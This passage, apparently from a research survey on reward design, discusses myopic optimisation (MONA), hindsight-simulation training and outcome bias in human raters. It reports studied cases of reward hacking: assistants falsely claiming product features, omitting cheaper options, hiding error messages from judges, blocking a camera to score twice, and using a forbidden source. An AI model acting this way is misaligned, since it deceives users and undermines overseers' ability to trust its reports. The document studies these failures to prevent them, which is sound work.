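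In the programming environment, an agent can also hack within a single step by writing a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. MONA does not prevent this. It happened in some runs, and the researchers removed the incentive by penalising long programs. They argue that single-step hacks are easier to spot, because the agent has fewer ways to hide them, and usually less dangerous, because one step can do less damage.

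Approval for individual steps can do damage, as a recent result with a different method shows. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent trained on both a judge's scores for its turns and the final outcome. After the thirtieth training update, the judge's scores kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The scores encouraged inspection and reflection, and the agent began gathering evidence for so long that it often stopped before committing to a result.

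Myopic training would probably not have prevented this, since each extra inspection could earn approval by itself. The fix was to reduce the weight on the judge's scores to zero between updates 20 and 30 and train on the outcome alone after that. This is the opposite of MONA's approach, and it suits tasks where the designer trusts the final score more than the judge.

Designers who use MONA also have to decide how much work counts as one step. Lindner suggested using the longest step in which the agent couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't reverse. For example, an agent with a day's research to do might work for an hour and then receive a score for its approach. Reinforcement learning from human feedback already resembles MONA in this respect, because developers typically train a chatbot on ratings of single responses.

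### The advice on when to use it

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA to train the AI systems of that time. Those systems could do only limited harm and their reward hacks were usually detectable, so the researchers preferred to improve monitoring and fix the reward. They saw MONA as preparation for systems whose hacks people could no longer find or fix in time, especially systems that could copy themselves.

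They made an exception for any safety property so important that even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. MONA might be worth using there despite its drawbacks, even in a system of modest ability, because ordinary training against an imperfect monitor can teach an agent to evade the monitor, as in the ransomware example.

The researchers don't appear to have changed this advice since, and there is still little evidence for revising it. Lindner told Filan that the team had begun with more realistic tasks but couldn't get ordinary multi-step training of language models to work well enough at the time. Lindner expected this to be much easier by 2025 and said a realistic demonstration would be the most useful next step. Heath's pilot covers only the board with the boxes. Nobody seems to have published an independent repeat of the two language-model experiments. Those experiments used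 a model now several generations old and a training procedure that Google DeepMind has not fully disclosed.

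## Experiments where rewarding forecasts taught the wrong behaviour

MONA relies on a judge who scores an action without waiting for its result. This can go badly when the action is advice, because people who have just received advice rate it by how well they expect things to turn out, and the advice itself shapes much of what they expect. Training on such ratings rewards an adviser for raising people's hopes, whether or not those hopes are justified.

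In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) produced this effect in shopping assistants built from language models and proposed a remedy called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. A simulator plays out what the user does with the advice and what happens next, and a judge sees the outcome before rating the advice. The Association for Computational Linguistics published the final version in July 2026.

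### An expectation the assistant can change

Let $z$ be the user's state of mind when the conversation ends, and $s$ the state of the world, such as whether a television has the resolution the user needs. $U(s,z)$ is the utility to expect when a user with that state of mind goes on to act in that world. The *foresight value* averages $U$ over the user's own belief $b$ about the world:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

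The *hindsight value* averages it over the belief $P^W$ of a world model, which has its own information $w$:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W(\cdot \mid w)}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

In the foresight value, $z$ determines both what the user does and how well the user expects it to go, while in the hindsight value it determines only what the user does. Good advice still earns a high score because it leads to a good choice, but the assistant can't raise the score by making a bad choice sound good. This separation requires $w$ to exclude the conversation, so if the simulator is a language model, the trainer has to leave the assistant's words out of its prompt.

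Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the listing for the cheapest set doesn't give its resolution. In this invented case, 30% of such sets have 8K. To the customer, a set with 8K is worth 1, a set without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the assistant admits that the listing doesn't give the resolution, the customer leaves without buying. If it claims that the set has 8K, the customer is 90% sure that it does, expects the purchase to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and buys. The purchase is actually worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average.

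| Basis of the score | Honest answer | False claim | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's expectation after the conversation | 0 | 0.8 | The false claim |
| A simulator that puts the chance of 8K at 30% | 0 | −0.4 | Honesty |
| A simulator that puts it at 45% | 0 | −0.1 | Honesty |
| A simulator that puts it at 60% | 0 | 0.2 | The false claim |
| A simulator that reads the conversation and puts it at 90% | 0 | 0.8 | The false claim |

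Training with a simulator can therefore teach honesty even when the simulator is quite wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant has no incentive to make the simulator's mistakes worse, because those mistakes don't depend on what the assistant tells the user. They are right, but the assistant can still benefit from an existing mistake, as it does when the simulator puts the chance at 60%. Persuasive wording can't raise that 60% to 90% unless the simulator reads the conversation.

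The simulation also has to run long enough for the consequences to arrive. If it stops after $N$ steps, the comparison between two conversations can be off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and with rewards between 0 and 1, that limit is 9 for a judge who sees no consequences, 3.1 after ten steps and about 0.05 after fifty. This result covers only the consequences that the judge doesn't get to see. It assumes that the judge sees the earlier ones accurately, so it gives no guarantee about a faulty simulator.

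### Shops, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about what to buy in an online shop, where to eat, and which online course to take. In each task the assistant helped a customer choose among three options, each with a price and eight features. A listing could mark each feature as present, absent or unspecified. Only the assistant could see the features. The customer had an absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some versions could see the prices or wanted the cheapest suitable option.

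The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small language models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, acted as the customer, the simulator and the judge. It talked to the assistants of two competing shops, decided what, if anything, to buy from each, and picked the service it preferred. The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons per task for training and another 1,000 for validation.

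With immediate feedback, the judge saw only the conversations. With *partial hindsight*, it also learned whether the chosen item met the requirement. With *oracle hindsight*, it received full information about the options. The researchers trained assistants on these comparisons with two algorithms. PPO fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains the assistant on that model's scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the assistant directly toward the preferred conversations, without a reward model.

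They scored true utility by what the customer bought:

- Buying nothing counts as 0.
- Buying something that fails the requirement counts as −1.
- Buying something suitable counts as the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

If two televisions have 8K and cost \$1,438 and \$1,860, a customer gets 1 for buying the cheaper one and 0.77 for buying the other.

The results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1, were:

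| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that failed their requirement, because only those purchases score below zero, and none scores below −1. They would have done better to leave without buying anything, yet their ratings were nearly perfect.

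With immediate feedback, utility fell steadily during training, and PPO lowered it more than DPO did. PPO keeps generating new conversations and adjusting toward those the reward model scores highly, which probably makes it better at finding claims that the judge rates well. Even a simulator no stronger than the assistant made utility positive, which supports the argument that the simulator needn't be very accurate. But the simulator only had to report whether an item met a stated requirement, which is an easy task. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same pattern with Llama-3-8B.

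In one example, an assistant trained with partial hindsight deceived a customer about something the simulated outcome didn't reveal. The customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at \$950 and \$770, and the listing for a third, at \$584, didn't specify. The assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that the \$584 model had adjustable racks. The assistant trained with partial hindsight recommended the \$950 model as the only suitable one and left out the one at \$770. The customer gets adjustable racks and never learns about the cheaper machine, so a judge who sees only the purchase has no reason to object. By the utility formula, the customer's utility loss is 0.19, far less than the loss of 2 from a useless dishwasher, but the recommendation is still deceptive.

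### Two hundred shoppers

To test the assistants on real people, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online and gave each one a shopping task from a set of ten. Half used a Llama-3-8B assistant trained with DPO on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with DPO on partial hindsight. Participants could ask about the feature they needed or the price, or decide whether to buy, and the assistant's replies came from a prepared set. Participants rated the service straight after deciding. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

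| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before they saw the result. Afterwards, ratings of the assistant optimised to make a good first impression fell by more than a point, while those of the hindsight-trained assistant did not change. The immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the hindsight-trained assistant, but not significantly for the other.

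The differences are large, and the hindsight-trained assistant did better in the individual tasks as well as on average. But the participants spent five minutes on an imaginary purchase, and the outcome was a single, indisputable fact. Much advice about a career or an illness, for instance, has consequences that take years to appear and that people interpret differently. Ten tasks are also a small sample of what people shop for.

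The study tests the finished assistants on people, but a language model supplied all the ratings used in training, so it doesn't test training on people's ratings. Liang and colleagues separately compared the model's judgments with people's in ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each. The model's preferred shop matched the majority's every time, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten is encouraging but would not be very surprising even if the true rate were only 80%.

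Outside the laboratory, developers still rely largely on ratings collected at the time of the interaction. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points this out and argues for methods that track how users' evaluations change afterwards.

### Effects beyond the shop

Training on shopping advice also changed how the assistants did on general tests of truthfulness. HaluEval asks a model to recognise made-up statements, and TrustLLM covers several kinds of trustworthiness. These are the scores for Llama-3-8B:

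| Test | Before training | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| HaluEval, summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| TrustLLM, average on made-up content | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| TrustLLM, change of answer to suit the user (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| TrustLLM, refusal to reveal private data | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

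The hindsight-trained assistant also beat the one trained on immediate feedback on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On HaluEval, much of the gap arose because immediate feedback made the original model worse, while hindsight training improved it only slightly. Hindsight training improved the model more on TrustLLM. Many of the differences are a few hundredths, and Liang and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between training runs, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

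The same research group then asked whether immediate feedback had confused the assistants about the facts or had only changed what they said. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, borrow a definition from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom bullshit is speech produced without regard for whether it is true. They ask the model a multiple-choice question to estimate its belief $p$ that a statement is true, record whether it asserts the statement to a customer ($y = 1$) or denies it ($y = 0$), and compute

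$$\text{index} = 1 - |r(p,y)|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim. A sincere model has a correlation near 1 and a consistent liar has one near −1, so both score near 0. A model whose claims have nothing to do with its beliefs scores near 1.

For this test, the researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest item in the shop. Training on immediate ratings had the following effect on how often Llama-3-8B told customers that the item had the feature they wanted:

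| What the assistant knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The item has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The listing doesn't specify | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The item lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285, and the model's beliefs changed much less than its claims did. Its claims had mostly stopped reflecting those beliefs, so more accurate beliefs about the products would not have fixed the problem.

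Training also made one form of misleading talk more harmful. *Paltering* means using true statements to create a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. Before training, paltering in a reply lowered the customer's utility by 0.49, other things being equal. After training, it lowered utility by 0.89, more than an unsupported claim did. A rule against false statements wouldn't catch paltering, but a simulated purchase could, because its result depends on whether the item suits the customer.

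The evidence on paltering is weaker than the evidence on false claims because a language model labelled which replies contained it, and people who did the same labelling hardly agreed with one another. However, the model matched the majority's label in 70% to 90% of cases.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

Showing a judge the outcome helps only if the judge can see the parts that matter. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when the judge can't. Their judge receives an observation $O(\tau)$ of an episode $\tau$ and forms a belief $B$ about what really took place. The judge then scores the episode by the return to expect under that belief:

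$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(\tau))}\big[G(\tau')\big]$$

The main example is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. The judge reads a log. If the installation doesn't appear in the log, the judge can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure.

In an invented example, an attempt succeeds half the time. A success is worth 2, a visible failure −1, a hidden failure −2, and skipping the job 0. A hidden failure is worse than a visible one because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. If the judge estimates that 20% of silent logs come from hidden failures, it gives a silent log a score of 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4.

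| What the assistant does | True value | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows any errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides any errors | 0 | 0.8 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.4 |

Training on these scores teaches the assistant to hide errors. A judge who suspected a hidden failure behind more than half of all silent logs would remove that incentive. But some installers print nothing when they succeed, and if the judge reads that silence as a sign of laziness, the assistant learns to fill the log with details the user would rather not see. Lang and colleagues call hiding errors *deceptive inflation* and filling the log with unwanted details *overjustification*. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving they did last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

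They prove that one or the other must appear whenever training on such a judge leads to a policy that is not truly the best, as long as each state produces a fixed observation and the best policy doesn't also get the top score. Write $E^+$ for the average amount by which the judge overestimates a policy's episodes and $E^-$ for the average underestimate. The judge's score for a policy is its true value plus $E^+ - E^-$. If the policy $\hat\pi$ beats the truly best policy $\pi^*$ in the judge's eyes but is worse in fact, then

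$$E^+(\hat\pi) - E^-(\hat\pi) > E^+(\pi^*) - E^-(\pi^*).$$

So either the judge overestimates $\hat\pi$ more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less, which is overjustification.

A trainer who knew the judge's beliefs could correct for them. If the judge praises a log that shows no errors because they believe nothing went wrong, the trainer can treat that as praise for nothing going wrong. In four small tests, Lang and colleagues found that this correction led to the best policy three times, though they attributed one of the three to luck. The correction can fail even when the trainer knows the judge's beliefs perfectly. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so the trainer can never learn from the judge's choices how much the user minds the suppression.

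*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), a theoretical sequel, makes the approach less demanding. No judge has a belief about every detail of an episode, so Lang and Forré model beliefs about a limited set of features. In their example, a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball, and human judges watching a video thought it was gripping the ball. A trainer who knew this could record that the judges like gripping and reward actual gripping from then on. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to work out what a judge believes, but they haven't tested this. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) extends the theory to a person and an assistant who work together while each observes only part of the situation.

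Newer experimental evidence also suggests that judging by visible results is not enough. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded small models for their final answers in a search task, and the models' use of a forbidden source rose from under 1% of questions to over 99%.

Liang and colleagues distinguish their problem, in which the judge doesn't know what will happen, from Lang's, in which the judge doesn't know what has already happened. The distinction is useful, but hindsight turns their problem into Lang's, because the judgment then depends on how much of the outcome the judge can see, and the dishwasher customer saw too little of it.

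### The objection from MONA

In their paper on MONA, Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent single-step hacks such as telling users what they want to hear. But they object that the hindsight feedback in RLHS gives the agent a reason to corrupt the consequences, just as approval based on a frozen model's loan decisions did. For future systems that surpass human abilities, they think it safer to keep foresight feedback and address single-step deception in other ways, such as *scalable oversight*, which means helping people judge work they couldn't evaluate unaided.

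The two methods protect against different things:

| | RLHS | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Typical failure | The assistant claims that a television has a feature it lacks | The agent blocks a camera so that it can score twice |
| What the agent corrupts | The judge's expectation | A later measurement |
| Remedy | Show the judge a simulated outcome | Stop later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions |
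| What the remedy depends on | A simulator that the agent's words don't reach, and a correct measure of the outcome | A judge whom a single action can't mislead |

Neither method would have solved the other's problem. In the shop experiment, the judge rates a whole conversation at once, so if the conversation counts as one step, MONA with immediate ratings would be the same training that produced the false claims. In the board game with the boxes, an accurate simulator would predict that blocking the camera leads to a reward of 2. A judge who saw only the simulated score would approve of this, though one who saw the simulated board might object.

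So the two sides conflict less than their opposite advice suggests. They still disagree about which danger will matter more and whether scalable oversight will work well enough to handle single-step deception without hindsight. No experiment has settled either question.

### Whose forecast it is

Despite its name, simulated hindsight is a forecast, because the judge gives the rating before any real customer has bought anything. RLHS therefore still trains on predicted consequences, but the prediction comes from a simulator that hasn't listened to the assistant rather than from a person who just has. Farquhar and colleagues also want the score to come from a forecaster outside the agent's influence.

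It is less clear how far the simulated customer is outside the assistant's influence. The customer has to read the advice for it to have any effect, so the assistant can still steer the customer toward any purchase that the simulator overrates. The frozen model in the loan experiment was open to the same influence, which did harm because the labels there were biased, whereas the final score in the shop reflected what the customer wanted. Simulation keeps the assistant from gaining by raising false hopes, but any error in how the outcome is measured still carries over into the reward.

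The assistant can still influence the judge, because the rating covers the conversation as well as the outcome. A charming assistant could therefore earn some credit for charm. Advice can also change what people want, as the paperclip advertisement did.

Leaving the agent's words out of the simulator's prompt is also possible only when the agent affects the world through a user's decision, as an adviser does. The simulator then needs to know the decision but not the conversation. An agent that writes programs or sends emails affects the world directly. A simulator can't predict what a program will do without taking the program as input, so training can reward the agent for writing programs whose simulated results look better than their real ones. Farquhar and colleagues worry about this situation, which the experiments with RLHS don't cover.

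Those experiments also don't show how much of the benefit came from hindsight itself. A judge who learned whether the television had 8K saw a consequence of the advice, but also learned a fact that the assistant had known all along. A judge who could check the listing before rating the conversation would have caught the false claim without any simulated purchase. None of the three training conditions (immediate feedback, partial hindsight and oracle hindsight) gave the judge the facts without the outcome. If the listing contains everything relevant, such a fact-check might have worked about as well, and it would count as foresight feedback from a better-informed overseer, which Farquhar and colleagues recommend. Simulation should have a clearer advantage when the consequences aren't written down anywhere, such as when a course turns out to be too hard for the person who took it.

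The methods could be combined by using a simulated outcome as the approval for one step and giving no credit for anything later. This would be one of the less safe ways to compute approval in Farquhar and colleagues' ranking. It would be easiest to defend for a step that affects the world only through a person's decision and whose outcome the agent can't tamper with. Testing it would require a task in which an agent can both mislead its judge within a step and interfere with a later measurement. Neither the shop nor the board with the boxes allows both.

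## Whether human judges score the decision or the result

Developers train many reward models on human ratings, so the models learn whatever influences those ratings. Raters who see an action's result can correct a mistaken opinion of the action, as the shoppers did when they marked down a deceptive assistant after learning what they had bought. But they may also give a sensible action a low rating because bad luck spoiled the result.

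### One operation, two results

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition has a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision twice, once after the operation succeeded and once after the man died. They knew the odds and everything else the decision-maker knew, so the result was not evidence of the decision's quality. Over seven such pairs of cases, they still rated the decision 0.70 points higher on average when it turned out well.

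In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people after preregistering their hypotheses and analysis. Each participant saw only one version.

| Decision | Raters | Scale | Mean after a good result | Mean after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses the bypass | 20 students | −3 to 3 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
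| Patient chooses the bypass | The same students | −3 to 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician chooses the bypass | 345 people online | −3 to 3 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient chooses the bypass | 347 people online | −3 to 3 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Man takes an 80% chance of \$300 over a sure \$200 | 40 students | −30 to 30 | 7.5 | −6.5 |

In the replication, the gap was 1.10 standard deviations for the physician's decision and 0.77 for the patient's, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 in the original. The change in design may explain the increase, since many of the students remembered and repeated their first answer.

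Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey questioned said results should not count, but all seven showed the bias anyway. Most of the online participants thought results should count. Only 44 disagreed, and their ratings differed by 0.64 standard deviations. So telling raters to ignore the result probably won't be enough.

The last row of the table comes from an experiment with gambles on a roulette wheel, where the students rating each decision had little reason to suspect that the decision-maker knew more than they did. Across four pairs of cases, they rated the riskier choice 9.9 points higher after a win than after a loss. They also rated a cautious choice 5.0 points higher when the rejected gamble would have lost than when it would have won.

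Outcome bias can also lead people to rate a worse decision above a better one. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a player draws from a mystery deck with an unknown share of red cards, then switches to an ordinary deck. A red card wins \$20. Switching makes sense after a black card but not after a red one, so a player who lost the first draw made a better decision by switching than one who won it. Yet after two wins, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the player decide for them and one became less willing. After two losses, 3 of 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

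Baron and Hershey think a result is useful evidence when the decision-maker knew something the judge doesn't, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive. The shopping assistant fits that description. Seeing the result therefore helps a rater most when the agent has hidden knowledge, and is most likely to mislead a rater who already knows the odds. The bias may also depend on what people are asked to rate. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* failed to reproduce an earlier finding that chance results affect how ethical a decision seems.

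### Two models of a preference

When people help to train an agent, they often watch two short clips of its behaviour and choose the better one. To learn a reward function from these choices, a trainer needs a formula that connects the two. The usual formula assumes that people go by *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within each clip:

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\text{clip 1}} r_t - \sum_{\text{clip 2}} r_t\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

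Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people go by *regret* instead, which measures how far each choice fell short of the best one available:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the values under the best policy, and the same function $\sigma$ gives the clip with less regret a higher probability of being preferred. In one of their examples, a car speeds toward a brick wall in the first clip, which ends before the crash. In the second, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second clip contains any damage, so the first has the higher partial return. The second has less regret, and most people would presumably prefer it.

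To test the two formulas, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a delivery van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, with a penalty for each move. They collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction error (cross-entropy, where lower is better) was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The regret formula typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 57%, and partial return about 54%. Regret fits better, but neither formula predicts individual choices well. With small sets of preferences, reward functions learned through the regret formula also led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned through partial return.

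Nothing in this game happens by chance, which limits what the result can say about outcome bias. Without chance, regret simplifies to

$$V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

so the data show that people care about where a clip leaves the agent as well as what it earned on the way. They can't show whether people forgive bad luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can rate either decisions or results, depending on their training and on how the question is put.

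### A gamble that loses

Suppose an agent can choose a guaranteed reward of 2 or a gamble that wins 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 with probability 0.1. The gamble is the better choice because it is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average. The agent gambles and loses, and a rater compares a clip of that loss with a clip of the agent taking the guaranteed 2.

The table shows how four raters would score the clips. The second rater uses the simplified formula above (with the sign reversed, so that higher is better), even though chance is now involved. The fourth scores the decision by its average value plus 10% of the difference that luck made.

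| What the rater goes by | Gamble, lost | Gamble, won | Sure 2 | Label after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the clip | −50 | 10 | 2 | Sure 2 is better |
| Rewards plus change in prospects | −54 | 6 | −2 | Sure 2 is better |
| Regret, with the sign reversed | 0 | 0 | −2 | Gamble is better |
| Average value, plus 10% of the luck | −1.4 | 4.6 | 2 | Sure 2 is better |

After a win, all four prefer the gamble. What a reward model learns from the labels depends on whether its input includes the result.

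The first case is a reward model that scores the action alone. When the gamble loses, the first rater's label lowers its score relative to the sure option. Over many comparisons, though, this rater prefers the gamble 90% of the time, so the model learns a difference of ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 in the gamble's favour. This is close to the true difference of 2 only by coincidence. If the gamble lost 500 instead of 50, it would be worth −41, but the labels and the learned difference would stay the same, because the labels record only how often the gamble beats the sure option, not how much is won or lost.

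A reward model that is given the result learns to rank winning above the sure 2, and the sure 2 above losing. This ranking is not enough to decide whether to gamble, because it is the same for a loss of 50 as for a loss of 500. Knox and colleagues use a similar gamble to prove that perfectly consistent labels based on partial return can fail to identify the best policy. If raters make mistakes at the rate $\sigma$ predicts, we can in principle infer the sizes of the gains and losses from how often they do so. But the sure 2 and a loss of 50 differ by 52, and at that difference a rater would prefer the losing clip only about once in $4 \times 10^{22}$ comparisons.

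With the randomness in the formula, the regret rater prefers the gamble 88% of the time, whether it wins or loses. A model that scores actions learns the correct difference of 2 from these labels. But because winning and losing get identical labels, nobody could work out from them what to do if the odds changed. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, suggest collecting both kinds of label, because labels that judge the result show that winning a lottery is better than losing, while labels that judge the decision show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

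The fourth rater most resembles the people in the bypass experiments. Adding only 4% of the luck would reverse the label after this loss, so someone who judges the decision almost entirely on its merits can give the same labels as someone who looks only at the result. Numerical ratings would distinguish these two raters. The fourth rater's scores for the gamble average 0.9 × 4.6 + 0.1 × (−1.4) = 4, its true value, because good and bad luck cancel. A trainer who expects outcome bias therefore has a reason to ask for scores instead of choices, or to hide the result. But the luck cancels only if the bias is proportional to it, which the experiments on outcome bias don't establish.

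### When a rating already includes the future

If people rate by regret but a trainer assumes they rate by partial return, the trainer estimates the advantage under the best policy, $A^* = Q^* - V^*$, and treats it as a reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that this does no harm if the estimate is exact, since rewarding advantages leaves the best policy unchanged. The agent also learns faster than it would from the true reward, because the best action at each step already has the highest immediate reward.

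Errors in the estimate can do more damage. Choices between clips of equal length depend only on the difference between the clips' totals, so adding the same constant to every step doesn't change the predicted choices. Suppose the renewal assistant needs three more emails to make a sale. Each email is the best action available and has an advantage of 0, while giving up has an advantage of −0.2. If the estimated advantages are all 0.2 too low, finishing the job earns −0.6 and giving up at once earns −0.4, so the assistant gives up. If they are all 0.1 too high, a pleasantry that changes nothing earns 0.1 every time, so the assistant keeps sending pleasantries and never closes the sale.

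In 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues compared agents that added up the learned advantages with agents that took the action with the highest one. Performance differed in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from whether the most rewarding loop (a series of steps that returns to its starting point) had a positive or negative total. They also found that the constant moves closer to 0 if the clips include steps after the end of an episode, all with a reward of 0. Taking the action with the highest learned advantage avoids the problem altogether, and is a form of myopic optimisation in which the human rating serves as the approval.

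Chatbot training usually rewards single responses and ignores later turns. Knox and colleagues consider this hard to justify if a rating measures only immediate reward. If a rating measures advantage, it already includes the response's effect on the rest of the conversation, so ignoring later turns is correct. But this works only to the extent that raters can foresee those effects, and the shoppers could not foresee them.

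### Ratings that depend on the agent's skill

The regret model compares an action with the best one available, but people may compare it with what they expect from this particular agent. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, had people train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a green area. Participants rated every step from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). For two rounds, the dog either walked through the green area, took a safe detour or took the shortest permitted route. In the third round it always took the detour. These are the average ratings for the first step of that round:

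| The dog's earlier behaviour | Rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Walked through the green area | +9.8 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 |
| Took the shortest permitted route | −10.8 |

The researchers model such ratings as the advantage over the agent's current policy. This explains why people praise the detour after watching a bad dog and criticize it after watching a good one, but not the −18.3, since an action the dog always takes has an advantage of 0. Perhaps those participants were impatient for some improvement.

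Pooling ratings from early and late in training will therefore give a reward model contradictory labels for the same action. Praise also tends to fade as an agent masters a task, and a fixed reward model can wrongly treat this as evidence that the action has become worse. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, avoids this by using each rating directly as the advantage in the next policy update. They used it to teach a robot five behaviours.

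A rater's expectations about the agent's skill matter most when an action is risky. In the gamble above, a rater who thinks the agent would win less than about 87% of the time should prefer the guaranteed 2. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested whether people reason this way about a simulated self-driving car. Some participants first watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched no video. All then compared pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. Those who had seen the crashes chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from the no-video group. The analysis covers 46 people per group and includes only answers they gave with extreme confidence.

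This caution can be useful, because a clip of a skilled manoeuvre doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will repeat it safely. Dandekar and colleagues simulated raters with different beliefs about an agent that sometimes moves at random near a cliff. When half of its moves were random, feedback from a rater who knew this led to an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for a rater who assumed perfect control. When no moves were random, wrongly assuming that half were lowered the return from 7.9 to 3.5. With 10% random moves, however, assuming perfect control led to a higher return than the correct belief did, 3.1 compared with 1.5. The researchers recommend telling raters about an agent's known limits and showing them its latest behaviour as training proceeds.

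### Asking a different question

A trainer can also try to change what raters respond to. In the delivery game, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about either immediate outcomes or better decision-making. With nine people per version, the question about outcomes moved choices significantly toward partial return. The question about decisions moved them only slightly toward regret, perhaps because people's choices were already closer to regret.

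Lessons had a stronger effect. People who learned to calculate partial return or regret followed that quantity more closely in the same game. When they moved on to a new game, only the lesson on partial return still had an effect. The researchers suspect that regret is tiring to calculate, and the people who learned it reported more trouble concentrating.

Another version of the game separates good decisions from good luck by adding tunnels that send the van to a random exit. Entering one is wise when the van is far from its destination, but not when it is close. Asking about decision-making again had no significant effect. The researchers also asked which path people would "prefer to start with", to direct attention to the rewards and to where the van ended up. That question unintentionally moved choices significantly toward regret. Each version had only ten people, so the wording needs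 testing on more raters before a trainer relies on it to remove outcome bias.

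## Learned forecasts against observed returns in games and language models

A critic learns from recorded results instead of human opinions, but its forecasts can still be wrong. Researchers can vary how much weight training gives to those forecasts while keeping everything else the same. Some of the earliest evidence comes from board games, where the rules determine who has won.

### Search values and game results

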